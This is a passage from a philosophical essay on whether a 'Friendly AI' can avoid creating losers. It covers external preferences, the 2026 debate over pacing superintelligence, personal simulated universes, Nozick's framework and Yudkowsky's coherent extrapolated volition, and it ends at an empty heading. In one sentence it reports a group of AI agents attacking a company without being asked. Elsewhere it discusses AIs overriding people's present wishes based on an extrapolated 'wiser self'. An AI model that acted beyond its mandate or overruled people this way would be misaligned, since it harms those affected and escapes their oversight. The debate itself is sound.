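The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that when governments add up what people want, they should not count external preferences, which are preferences about what other people get. Adding up preferences seems fair, he reasons, because each person counts for one and nobody for more than one. Suppose a town can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre, and some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their wishes, each swimmer benefits from his own preference and also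 from theirs. Dworkin calls this a form of double counting.

His more serious example concerns a scarce medicine. Suppose many healthy citizens are racists who want a white patient to have it instead of a black patient who needs it more. If the government counts their wishes, the black patient's chance of treatment depends partly on how much other people respect him. The method was meant to treat everyone as an equal, but its result would rest on contempt. An AI that tried to satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible would make the same mistake unless its designers left such wishes out.

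H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, objected that no one is counted twice. The swimmer and his admirer each have a preference, and each preference counts once. Leaving out the admirer's preference would count the admirer as less than one person. Hart also denied that people who want to restrict others must despise them. Elias may think his neighbours are his equals in every way and still want to save their souls.

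Hart seems right about the arithmetic, but Dworkin's conclusion doesn't depend on it. If the racists outnumber the sick, counting their wishes makes who gets the medicine depend on how popular each patient is, and a sick person has no fair way to defend herself against that. This is a good reason to keep such wishes out of the decision. Elias may still lose, as Greg may, but his grief gives him no claim that the AI should have stopped his neighbours from learning.

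Dworkin also recognised that personal and external preferences can be hard to separate. Jewish law traditionally requires ten adults for certain communal prayers. If an AI helps the tenth member of a small congregation find a life he prefers elsewhere, the other nine can no longer say those prayers. They may not want to control how he lives, but they need him for their own religious practice. Their loss still counts under Dworkin's filter, and an AI could prevent it only by finding them another member or by keeping the tenth man where he doesn't want to be.

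### One decision about superintelligence

The congregation could advertise for a tenth member, and Prude and Lewd, in Sen's story, could at least read different books. But a world either contains a superintelligence or it doesn't, so people who want one and people who want none can't both get their way. A ban also has to bind everyone, because one builder can break it. If five companies could each build a superintelligence, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five hold back is only 59%.

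Many people want superintelligence delayed or banned. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, wrote an open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories. The proposed ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely and strong public support for developing it. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute published at about the same time, 64% said superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never exist. Only about 5% favoured fast development without regulation.

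The institute is an advocacy group, and the poll predates the events of 2026. The 64% also combines two groups: people who would accept superintelligence after convincing proof of safety, and people like Dee, who would lose even if nothing went wrong. They might agree on a ban this year but disagree once that proof arrived.

Other people would lose from waiting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Delay could also keep people poor for longer. Roughly 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, although they would lose from a delay only if the growth from AI would have reached them.

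Delaying advanced AI could cause or prevent millions of deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths from the day it arrived, a four-month delay would result in nearly seven million more deaths. But eight billion people are alive, so if the delay lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 1 in 1,200, it would reduce the number of deaths on average.

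A delay that is better for people on average can still be worse for someone who dies waiting. Suppose Vera has a disease that will kill her within five years unless an AI finds a cure, while her neighbour Will is healthy. Building a superintelligence now carries a 10% risk of killing everyone. If it doesn't, it has a 50% chance of producing the cure in time. Waiting five years reduces that risk to 2%.

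| Person | Chance of survival if people build now | Chance of survival if people wait |
|---|---|---|
| Vera | 45% | 0% |
| Will | 90% | 98% |

Vera and Will could agree on every figure and still want opposite things. Unlike the patients who didn't know whether they were allergic to a drug, each knows in advance which choice is worse for them. Money can't settle their conflict either. Chen could pay Ana for her lost wages, but nobody can pay Vera after she has died waiting, and nobody would be left to pay Will after an extinction.

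This conflict is some of the best support for the objection to Friendly AI, because building and waiting each leave someone with worse prospects than the other would. But the objection then applies to waiting as well as building. A critic who says that no superintelligence could be friendly because it would endanger Will has to explain how a ban could be friendly to Vera, whose prospects it would worsen.

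### The dispute over pace

In 2026 the people building AI began to argue openly about how fast to develop it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among them that AI may soon need a slowdown, but that any lab would lose too much by slowing down alone. Since July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

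The letter asks for the ability to slow down, which is easier to support than an actual slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports how much the signatories disagree. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a planned response to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive.

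In September Amodei went further and said that companies must slow down, because AI has started to speed up AI research and because a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July without being asked to. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

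Amodei's main rival, Sam Altman of OpenAI, agreed with him. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that Amodei also wants to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. A slowdown that binds everyone could benefit a company that is already ahead. This is a reason to examine his argument carefully, but not to reject it.

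The two governments with the most power over the proposed AI slowdown were unenthusiastic. Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Donald Trump refused it and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep American dominance. Trump treats the decision as a race between countries, in which first place is a positional good.

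Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for slowing AI development without stopping it. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He says his company, Anthropic, would stop if it came to believe that people could not build it safely. He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which companies could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has promised to try 14 days.

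Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He estimates that AI able to automate nearly all white-collar work would arrive about three and a half to five months later with a wait of 60 to 90 days, and about four weeks later with a wait of 14 days, though he admits that these figures are very uncertain. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China.

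Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had understood Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to about 50 km/h. He revised that figure to 85 after reading about the 14 days, and he thinks the driver has to stop.

A slower pace is an uneven compromise. It best suits people like Will, who want superintelligence eventually and have time to wait. Dee objects to any world with machine minds, so a delay only postpones her loss. For a patient with three months to live, a four-week delay could make no difference or could lead to her death, depending on when the cure would have come.

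### A universe for each person

Yampolskiy (2019) suggests in *Personal Universes* that if people can't agree on one world, superintelligent systems could run a separate simulated universe for each person and keep adjusting it to suit its occupant. This would avoid having to combine people's values, which he doubts anyone can do without sacrificing some people's interests. He assumes that AI can learn what each person wants. He later published the same proposal in a journal under the title *Metaverse*.

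A person could enter a simulated universe in two ways. She could keep her biological body, which robots would feed and look after while she experienced the simulation. Or a computer could run a copy of her mind, which would be easier to back up and modify, though she might doubt that the copy was her. Yampolskiy expects the simulations to become indistinguishable from reality, and he thinks it would probably be best if people forgot they were in one. The owner of a universe could choose to make it dangerous or unfair, live as a king or a slave, and undo anything they regretted.

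The idea works well for conflicts over what people's own surroundings should be like. One person can live without cars and another can race them all day. Elias could pray in a town where everybody prays. Yampolskiy claims that the arrangement is strictly better for every possible agent except those who want others to have less of what they want. Conflicts with such people are among the hardest to settle.

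Greg wants Ana to suffer. The AI could show him a simulated Ana in misery, but he hates the real one, who is living happily in another universe. The simulation will satisfy him only if he doesn't know it is one. Elias, whose motives are kinder, has the same problem because he wanted to save his actual neighbours. If they didn't know, both men would be like Carl, the novelist with the invented fan letters, who was happy but didn't have what he wanted.

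Each person could rank first in a universe of his own, but only if others in it ranked below him. Yampolskiy allows that these others could be philosophical zombies, which behave like people but feel nothing. A king with a thousand such courtiers would have no real admirers, and he might be horrified to learn it. If the courtiers do have feelings, their interests matter morally, and the AI has created a thousand subjects who lose out so that one man can have high status.

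Private universes cannot settle the decision about superintelligence, because a superintelligence has to run them. Dee would get a world without machine minds, but a machine mind would maintain it, so she would have lost before her world began. Yampolskiy says that if one of the AIs failed, the danger would be limited to a single simulated universe and its inhabitants. But his proposal also needs a system to share out computing power and protect the physical machines, and he counts securing this outer reality among the unsolved problems. Whatever controls the machines would have the kind of power over people that Sparrow calls domination.

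### What people would give up

Most people don't want to live alone with imitations of their friends. Yampolskiy allows two or more people to share a universe if they can agree on its values, with a "divorce" option if they can't. He admits that a shared universe would suit each of them less well than a separate one. Suppose a wife wants to live by the sea and her husband wants to live in the mountains. Each can live in the preferred place with an imitation spouse or in a less suitable place with the real one. If she chooses the sea, he loses her, and a perfect copy may not console him. Separate universes were meant to remove such disagreements, but they return as soon as people care about living together.

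Leaving could also be difficult. If the AI makes a man forget that he is in a simulation, he can't ask to leave, because he thinks he is already in the real world. Yampolskiy suggests asking users for feedback outside the simulation, while they watch a recording of their lives. A man who came out to do this could decide whether to go back in. But each visit would interrupt the forgetting, which was meant to keep him from feeling that nothing around him is real.

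Nozick had doubted in his 1974 book that people would want such a life. He imagined an experience machine that could make you believe you were writing a great novel while you floated in a tank, and he expected most people to refuse it because they want to do things, not only feel as if they had done them. Their refusal may partly reflect attachment to the life they know. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students in 2010 to imagine they were already in such a machine, 46% of those told nothing about their real lives chose to stay. People who grew up in a personal universe might therefore be as reluctant to leave it as we would be to enter one.

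### Communities that people can leave

Nozick's own proposal, in the last part of the book, is a "framework for utopia" in which real people live together. He begins by imagining that you could create any world and fill it with anyone you liked, but that everyone in it was as free as you to create another world and leave. If you made yourself emperor and had the others do all the work, they would leave. A world lasts only if nobody in it can imagine a better one that would also last. Nozick argues that people in a lasting world would receive about as much as their presence is worth to the others, because anyone who received less could find better terms elsewhere.

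Real people can't create worlds, so Nozick's practical version is a large number of communities with different rules. A state above them protects people from force, theft and fraud, and makes sure they can leave their community. Within those limits, a community could be much stricter than the state and ban meat, money or AI. Nozick thought it absurd to look for one kind of society that would be best for everyone, because people differ so much.

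The framework does not enforce external preferences. Nozick distinguishes people who want their ideal community to exist somewhere, people who hope to persuade everyone to join it, and people who would force everyone into it. The framework suits the first group and lets the second try to persuade others. The third group will always oppose it, and Nozick remarks that you can't satisfy people who will be dissatisfied unless others are dissatisfied. Elias can run a devout village and send out missionaries, but he can't stop residents from leaving.

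The framework gives people who want rank more hierarchies to join, made up of real people. A gardener, for example, can join a community that admires gardening. But villages can't let everyone who wants to rule do so. If each village has 100 people and one chief, at most one person in a hundred can be chief, and the other 99 have to be willing to stay. An AI could make moving easier in many ways, such as by finding a suitable village, translating the language and building a house, but it could not bring along a parent or friend who wanted to remain.

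Some decisions also affect every village at once. Banning AI does not protect a community from a superintelligence built in the next valley, and Vera gets no cure if all the valleys have agreed not to build a superintelligence. A village without AI could perhaps survive beside a superintelligence, as some Amish communities live near American cities, but it would depend on the superintelligence continuing to leave it alone.

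The state, or an AI in its place, must also decide what counts as force and what people need to have a real chance to leave, and its decisions apply in every community. Nozick saw that children make this especially hard. Suppose a couple join a village with no screens and no outside visitors to bring up their daughter in their faith. Her right to leave is of little use if nobody tells her that other villages exist, but if the AI tells her, it gives her knowledge that her parents moved there to keep from her.

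## Whether the losers would agree if they knew more

The daughter may tell a visitor that she is happy in the village. But if she has never heard of anywhere else, we would learn more by asking what she would say after seeing a few other places. Some defenders of Friendly AI likewise hold that an AI should answer to everyone's informed judgement rather than their present one, and they expect many objectors to change their minds once they know more.

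### Disagreements about facts

The easiest case is the planet where the Dexters and Sinisters fight over which side of the road to drive on, since one party is mistaken about which side is safer. Yudkowsky adds that the inhabitants would call it a moral issue and take sides partly out of loyalty. So a dispute can look like a conflict of values to everyone involved even when it depends on a question of fact.

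Most disputes mix the two. In another of his examples, a woman proposes that an AI give only half as much weight to requests from people whose surnames begin with P. She says they give 90% of all mime performances and deserve what they get. An AI can check that figure, and if it is false, her argument fails by her own standards. But she also says that living among such people as equals would cause her anguish, and statistics won't change that.

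Yudkowsky wanted an AI to correct its own programmers in the same way. Suppose a programmer tells it to hide terminal diagnoses from patients because he wants them to live longer and believes bad news shortens lives. If the belief is false, the AI should keep his concern for the patients but discard the belief and tell them the truth.

### What human minds share

Correcting people's factual mistakes still leaves differences in what they want. In 2001 Yudkowsky hoped to deal with these by basing the AI's values on what humans have in common. He divided a mind into three layers. The bottom layer contains the complex traits that at least 99% of people share, the middle layer contains the strength of each trait, which varies from person to person, and the top layer contains an individual's own beliefs and ideas. The AI would build its values from the lower two layers, so the programmers' own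 beliefs would not matter.

He then imagined combining everyone's preferences. Selfish wishes mostly cancel out, because each person wants good things for someone different. Wishes for fair treatment add up, because they favor the same outcome. Suppose 100 people each want to own everything, with a strength of 10, and also want equal shares, with a strength of 1. Any one person's takeover has a total support of 10, while equal shares have 100.

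Selfish wishes cancel out only if people want different things. If 60 of the 100 belong to one religion and each wants it to rule, with a strength of 10, their shared selfish wish has a support of 600 and doesn't cancel out. Even when a wish does cancel out, the person who held it doesn't get what she wanted.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a new goal for a Friendly AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better, and then act where those wishes agreed. He called this coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

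He uses "volition" to mean what someone really wants, even when they choose something else by mistake. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A, but his volition is box B, so giving him box A wouldn't help him.

To extrapolate people's volitions, the AI would model their minds and predict how their wishes would change under four conditions:

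- **If they knew more.** Fred learns where the diamond is.
- **If they thought faster.** Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks gets the equivalent of another week to think, and finds a simpler way.
- **If they were more the people they wished they were.** Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. The AI finds that Fred really acts out of hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. Killing Steve is therefore not part of his volition.
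- **If they had grown up farther together.** The AI predicts how people would influence one another, since nobody forms her values alone.

The AI would also keep track of how much to trust each prediction. "Spread" measures how unpredictable a person's future wishes are. "Muddle" measures self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if you gave him one and complain if you didn't. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would agree only after long education and argument, and at a long distance she would find the result incomprehensible.

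### When wishes diverge

A wish can be coherent without being unanimous. It is more coherent when more people share it and hold it strongly and consistently, and less coherent when others oppose it. Yudkowsky says that a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. He gives no formula, but if we multiply the number of people by the strength of their preference, 10 people who each care seven times as much as 60 others outweigh them by 70 to 60.

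The AI should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

If people's wishes still diverge, the AI should leave the matter alone. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of Yudkowsky's proposal, gives the example of people who agree that nothing should turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should protect them from the paperclip maximizer and let them choose their own pizza. If it finds no agreement about anything, it should shut down safely, and the designers should suspect that they defined volition badly.

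People can go on disagreeing about pizza toppings for ever, but the decision to build a superintelligence is harder to leave open. Like the private universes, CEV needs a superintelligence to run it, so Dee would have lost the world she wants, one without machine minds, before CEV even started. Yudkowsky does say that the system would replace itself or shut down if our extrapolated volitions turned out to be against having it. But Dee would have to hope that enough people, once wiser, agreed with her.

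### What protects a minority

A minority that feels strongly can block a majority that hardly cares. Arbital predicts that this will protect animals, even though they have no vote themselves. In a world of plenty, few people would gain much from hurting them, and even a small number of committed vegans could outweigh the rest.

Yudkowsky also considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers may switch the AI off before they finally set it running, but they may not steer it towards an outcome they prefer. For the same reason, he refused to write a bill of rights into the first version. He expected that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He thought humanity's extrapolated volition would probably add one itself.

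A libertarian might ask why the AI doesn't follow each person's own volition. Yudkowsky replied that a shared process could later hand control to individuals, but a process that began with separate individuals could never change the programmers' rules for how people affect one another, even if those rules were wrong. He also worried about babies, who at six months may have no wish to become adults.

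Yudkowsky admitted that none of this guarantees a minority's safety. Suppose that, after extrapolation, 80% of people are selfish and 20% care about fairness. The 80% might let anyone with a computer create innocent conscious beings and torture them, or might take the vote away from the 20%. He called this "a real possibility". When a questioner said this worried him, Yudkowsky pointed to the Last Judge and said any stronger protection would mean the programmers were taking over the world.

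### Second thoughts

According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered CEV obsolete almost as soon as he published it. He mainly objected that his essay had confused a description of a pleasant world with a procedure for finding out what world people want. He still favoured CEV as the procedure, though he added that he might scrap it entirely in 2005.

In his correction, Yudkowsky decided that his rules about coherence, including the one that makes vetoes easier, were meant for the pleasant world and might have no place in the starting procedure. He feared that if every change needed broad agreement, people could never escape the programmers' first mistakes. But those rules also provided much of the protection for minorities.

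Arbital is more cautious, recommending CEV at most for a project's second advanced AI, after the first has done a limited task that removes the immediate danger. It also presents CEV as a procedure rivals could accept in advance, just as two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree to settle the matter by experiment. People who disagree about the future might agree to let an AI work out what everyone would want, as long as nobody has yet seen the answer.

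Arbital proposes a check on a selfish majority. After extrapolating everyone's wishes, the AI uses the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors to determine whether they would approve the result. If they would reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out the extrapolated wishes that people would act on without regard for anyone else if they had the power. If the contributors would reject the second result too, the AI shuts down. This might save the artificial beings from torture, but it gives the AI's builders a veto that farmers in Senegal don't have.

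Protecting minorities can also be dangerous. Arbital suggests combining people's wishes through a kind of parliament, an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, in which delegates for different views bargain with one another. In Bostrom's original version, each delegate has a chance of becoming dictator if the bargaining fails. In a note from 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and an empty universe is worth 0, a random dictator is worth this much to the other 99%:

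```
0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01
```

They would do better with an empty universe, so the 1% could demand nearly everything in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody should start from this baseline. He added that anyone who can't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to build CEV.

### The person who calls the result awful

Suppose the AI finishes its work and shows the predicted future to Marta, a grandmother of six. She sees that people live for thousands of years and hardly anyone has children, and she says it is awful.

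Yudkowsky expects reactions like Marta's, because he thinks something about a much better future is certain to horrify us, just as the year 2000 would have horrified Americans in 1800. He writes that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a CEV and are appalled to find no glorious deaths in battle in the result. Marta's horror therefore doesn't prove that the AI has made a mistake, but it isn't evidence that the AI is wise either, since a faulty AI could horrify her too.

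When someone asked what happens if a person disagrees with the CEV, Yudkowsky gave several possible explanations. Applied to Marta, they lead to different verdicts:

- **She may be missing something.** She assumes that people without children are lonely, and in this future they aren't. If that was her only complaint, she is mistaken.
- **Her own extrapolated volition may differ from humanity's.** She would still want a world full of children after centuries of thought. In that case she has made no mistake, and the others have outvoted her.
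- **The AI may have extrapolated badly.** Then she is right, and the Last Judge should say no.

Yudkowsky also said that a CEV has no moral authority and that he would feel no obligation to change his opinions to match it. He would not expect Marta to change hers.

Marta can also be mistaken and still lose. A boy of seven whose parents throw out his toy rabbit probably won't mind when he is 40, but he is miserable now. Perhaps Marta would come to like a world without children after 300 years of reflection. Until then, she has to live in a world she hates, and she may never become the person who would approve of it.

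If only informed desires count towards welfare, Marta as she is now has lost nothing, because a wiser Marta would approve. That seems right for Fred, who would be glad to get the diamond as soon as he opened box B. It is much less convincing for Marta, because her informed desires are so different from her present ones.

### Whether wiser people would agree

CEV can satisfy most objectors only if their wishes grow more alike as they learn and think. Yudkowsky gave some reasons to expect this. He argued that many disagreements rest on factual mistakes or on impulses people would rather not have, and that hateful wishes tend to cancel out when combined, while kind ones add up. For example, Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everyone well.

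In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the idea that most humans would converge on the same values a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He starts from Yudkowsky's warning that an AI with slightly wrong values and enormous power could make the future worthless. If its definition of happiness were a little off, for example, it might fill the universe with something that isn't quite happiness. Carlsmith asks why the same would not be true of a person whose values differ slightly from another's. Some of his friends would accept a universe of people in experience machines, or one perfect experience repeated for ever. Yudkowsky regards both as disasters. If the friends kept these views after reflection, they would be almost as dangerous to Yudkowsky as a paperclip maximizer.

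People may agree now only because they face familiar choices. Carlsmith borrows the writer Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines around San Francisco, which share a track for several stops and then separate towards opposite ends of the map. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible and someone who cares only about preventing suffering can both support a children's hospital. With unlimited power, the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer to empty it. More thought needn't bring them together, because a false belief leads to failed predictions but nothing comparable happens to a person with the "wrong" values.

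Carlsmith doesn't conclude that people are paperclip maximizers to one another. He thinks a great many humans would produce a far better future than paperclips, and he doubts several of the argument's assumptions.

Defenders can also reply that CEV needs only limited agreement. Sarma thinks an AI can be aligned without getting everyone to agree, and compares extrapolation to the philosopher John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium", in which a person adjusts her principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Two people can each reach an equilibrium and still disagree. But an AI could still prevent extinction and cure cancer without settling what happiness is.

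This reply makes CEV more plausible but less useful against the objection that someone must always lose. The AI may do less when people agree less, and it will tend to leave open the questions on which their interests conflict. Elias, for example, might still want his neighbours to pray even if he knew everything about them.

Recent writers have mostly tried to avoid relying on convergence. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that all humans share a hidden goal an AI could discover. It holds that people have the detailed morality of their own culture instead. *Positive Alignment* (2026) doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, and plans for many people and systems pursuing different goals. These are different starting assumptions rather than experimental results, and nobody can yet test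 what eight billion people would want after centuries of reflection.

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also doubt that most people would converge on the right values and act on them. They are more hopeful about bargaining between people who still disagree. Someone who wants to preserve the Earth's forests and someone who wants to build cities around distant stars could both get most of what they want. But threats can ruin a bargain, for example when 1% of people are willing to create a hell.

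### Which wiser self

Even one person may have many possible wiser selves. If Marta read philosophy and then spent ten years in a convent, she might end up with different values than if she had done these things in the opposite order. Yudkowsky accepted that different versions of Fred would write different AIs, and that reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different final results. He didn't much mind, as long as each result was a good place to live. He also wanted the AI to keep people's options open when their possible wiser selves differed. But someone who would flourish under one definition and not under another has reason to care which one the programmers choose.

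A very wise self might also give terrible advice. A comment on Arbital discusses an objection by the philosopher David Sobel. On this objection, a perfect version of Marta might find her ordinary life so inferior to its own that it would recommend death. The commenter suggests limiting the wiser self to knowledge and skills that the real Marta could acquire with enough time and resources. It would then see her as misinformed rather than hopeless. This is a sensible fix, but it requires someone to decide which kinds of wisdom should count.

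Another commenter asks how much weight each person's wishes should have. Alice wants equal weight for every living human. Carol, who is rich, wants weight to follow present influence, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants to include future generations. Arbital favours equal weight for living people because it is simple and includes everyone who could object now. But people may choose a rule based on what they expect to gain from it, and the AI can't settle the question by extrapolating everyone's wishes, because it would first need to know how to weigh them.

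The philosophers Robert Boyles and Jeremiah Joaquin raise similar worries in a 2020 reply to Luke Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom, who had defended Friendly AI. They give three reasons to think that an AI built to follow the values we would have under better conditions would not be very friendly.

- **There are too many conditions.** "If we knew more" could mean endlessly many things, and programmers would have to specify them all. The best reply is that an AI could learn what people mean. If a friend asks for orange juice and the fridge has only lemonade, you can guess what she would want without a list of every possible fridge.
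- **It is hard to say which values are better than our present ones.** Yudkowsky's answer is to begin with each person's own idea of wisdom, see what a slightly wiser version of her would count as wisdom, and repeat. This avoids imposing the programmers' ideal, but someone who starts with a bad idea of wisdom may end up with a worse one.
- **Better conditions need not produce better values.** A torturer who learned more about pain might only become better at his job. Yudkowsky can reply that most people also wish to be kinder, and that the AI would take this into account. But he called his own evidence for this worthless, and his example of the selfish 80% concedes that he may be wrong.

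The last difficulty is the most serious, because better engineering might solve the other two, but it can't make people kind.

### An excuse for any harm

A tyrant could tell anyone, "You would agree if you were wiser." In 1958 the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers who claim to speak for people's "real" selves can oppress those people in the name of the people's own freedom. Yudkowsky shares the worry about human rulers. He thinks that if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow a person's volition while that person protests.

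Yudkowsky makes an exception for a superintelligence. People are bad at extrapolating what someone else would want, and they like to meddle, whereas an AI might really know what Fred would want. He also thinks a powerful AI can do wrong by obeying. Suppose a genie warns Fred that his wish will kill him, Fred angrily tells it to follow orders, and it does. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between this and the genie shooting Fred.

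The genie case is convincing because Fred would be dead within minutes and would surely have regretted his wish. It gives much less support to overruling Marta about what kind of world she should live in for the next 20 years. She would also have no way to check the AI's claim about her wiser self. Yudkowsky even thought a CEV would hurt people if it argued with them or showed its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. He wanted it to "shut up and help". If it harmed Marta by mistake, she might never hear a reason she could dispute.

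*Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human aspirations, objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down", so the AI would tell a lie out of kindness if idealised humans approved of it. It instead proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that no wish can override, even an extrapolated one. It argues that people need these things to achieve almost any goal. Yudkowsky would presumably object that this is a short bill of rights with its own mistakes. The floor would stop an AI from lying to Marta about her future, but the AI might still give her that future openly and lawfully.

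### Objectors who agree, and losers who remain

Better-informed judgement can lead some people to object and others to stop objecting. In this table, some of the people from earlier cases learn all the relevant facts and have time to think.

| Person | Present judgement | Likely informed judgement | Worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, who fears that AI traffic lights cause crashes, though they save him a minute | Objects | Approves | No |
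| Widow whose AI companion keeps her from her friends | Approves | Objects | Yes |
| Student whose chatbot never mentions the Pell Grant | Has no complaint | Objects | Yes |
| Translator who loses her career to AI | Objects | May accept the policy | Yes |
| Elias, whose neighbours stop praying | Objects | Probably still objects | By his own account |
| Vera, who will die if people wait to build superintelligence | Objects to waiting | Could go either way | Yes |

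The appeal to informed wishes removes objections like Ben's, since he was wrong about a fact and had nothing to lose. An AI that followed informed wishes would also have to treat the widow and the student better, because it couldn't use their silence as an excuse.

The translator, by contrast, might sincerely agree that her country was right to adopt the AI once she had talked to migrants who can now speak to their doctors. But she would still have lost her career and income.

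Vera already knows every figure and has thought about little else. She might decide that waiting is right because it protects her neighbour Will and billions of other people. If she does, she will no longer object to the policy, but she will still die within five years.

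## What is owed to those who still lose

Vera's death would be a loss on any theory of welfare, even if she accepted the policy that led to it. But the loss doesn't by itself make the policy unfriendly to her. The objection to Friendly AI also requires the claim that an AI is never friendly if anyone loses because of it. Philosophers disagree about when it is acceptable to leave someone worse off, and their answers differ most clearly when something is scarce.

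Suppose an AI that allocates a hospital's drugs has five doses of one drug left. Hana will die unless she gets all five. Five other patients need one dose each, and no more doses will arrive in time. The table shows what four principles imply, depending on what would happen to the others without the drug. In the last column, the hospital could turn the five doses into a weaker medicine for 100,000 people.

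| Principle | Five others would die | Five others would spend a month in bed | 100,000 others would spend a month in bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-harm rule | No option is acceptable | No option is acceptable | No option is acceptable |
| Aggregate benefit | Treat the five | Treat Hana | Treat the 100,000 |
| Max-min | Tie | Treat Hana | Treat Hana |
| Contractualism | Treat the five, according to Scanlon | Treat Hana | Depends on when we judge |

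### A rule against leaving anyone worse off

Under a strict no-harm rule, an AI is unfriendly if it leaves anyone worse off than they would have been under another available option. Treating the five leaves Hana worse off, treating Hana leaves the five worse off, and doing nothing leaves all six worse off. Since every option breaks the rule, the rule can't help the AI choose.

Using inaction as the baseline would make the rule workable, but the AI could then leave the drug in a cupboard and still count as friendly to all six.

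This version works better when an AI could help some people only by attacking others. It forbids the AI from killing Billy, the healthy passer-by, for his organs, and most people agree that it shouldn't. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D’Alessandro (2024) notes that a morality of rules and duties looks like an attractive target for AI, partly because it is popular and relatively easy to put into practice, though he doubts that it would make advanced AI safe. Even with inaction as the baseline, the rule is too strict for ordinary life. An AI that sends out an ambulance delays the drivers who pull over for it, so the rule would forbid sending the ambulance.

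### Adding up the benefits

An AI could instead choose whatever produces the most total benefit. Suppose each patient who survives will live another 50 years, or 600 months. If all six would otherwise die, treating the five gains 3,000 months of life and treating Hana gains 600. If the others would only spend a month in bed, treating five of them gains five months at most, so Hana gets the drug. But if more than 600 people face a month in bed, their months add up to more than hers, and the AI lets her die to spare them that month.

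The philosopher John Rawls objected in 1971 that this kind of reasoning ignores the separateness of persons. A man can sensibly have a painful operation now in return for better health later, because he both suffers and benefits. Adding up benefits across a society treats everyone in it as if they were one person. But the 100,000 extra months out of bed are spread across 100,000 people, one month each, and Hana gets nothing in return for her life.

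People who favour adding up losses can reply that ignoring numbers is disrespectful too. If an AI tossed a coin to decide whether to save Hana's life or the lives of five others, the five could ask why their lives together counted for no more than hers. This is a good reply when each person would lose the same amount, but it is much weaker when one person would lose her life and the others would lose a month.

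Developers might aim for the greatest total benefit for technical reasons rather than moral ones. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that reinforcement learning trains an AI to maximise its total reward over time, so such an AI is probably easier to align with moral theories that also maximise something. Rights are harder to build in because they limit what anyone may do to a person, however large the benefit to others.

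### Putting the worst-off first

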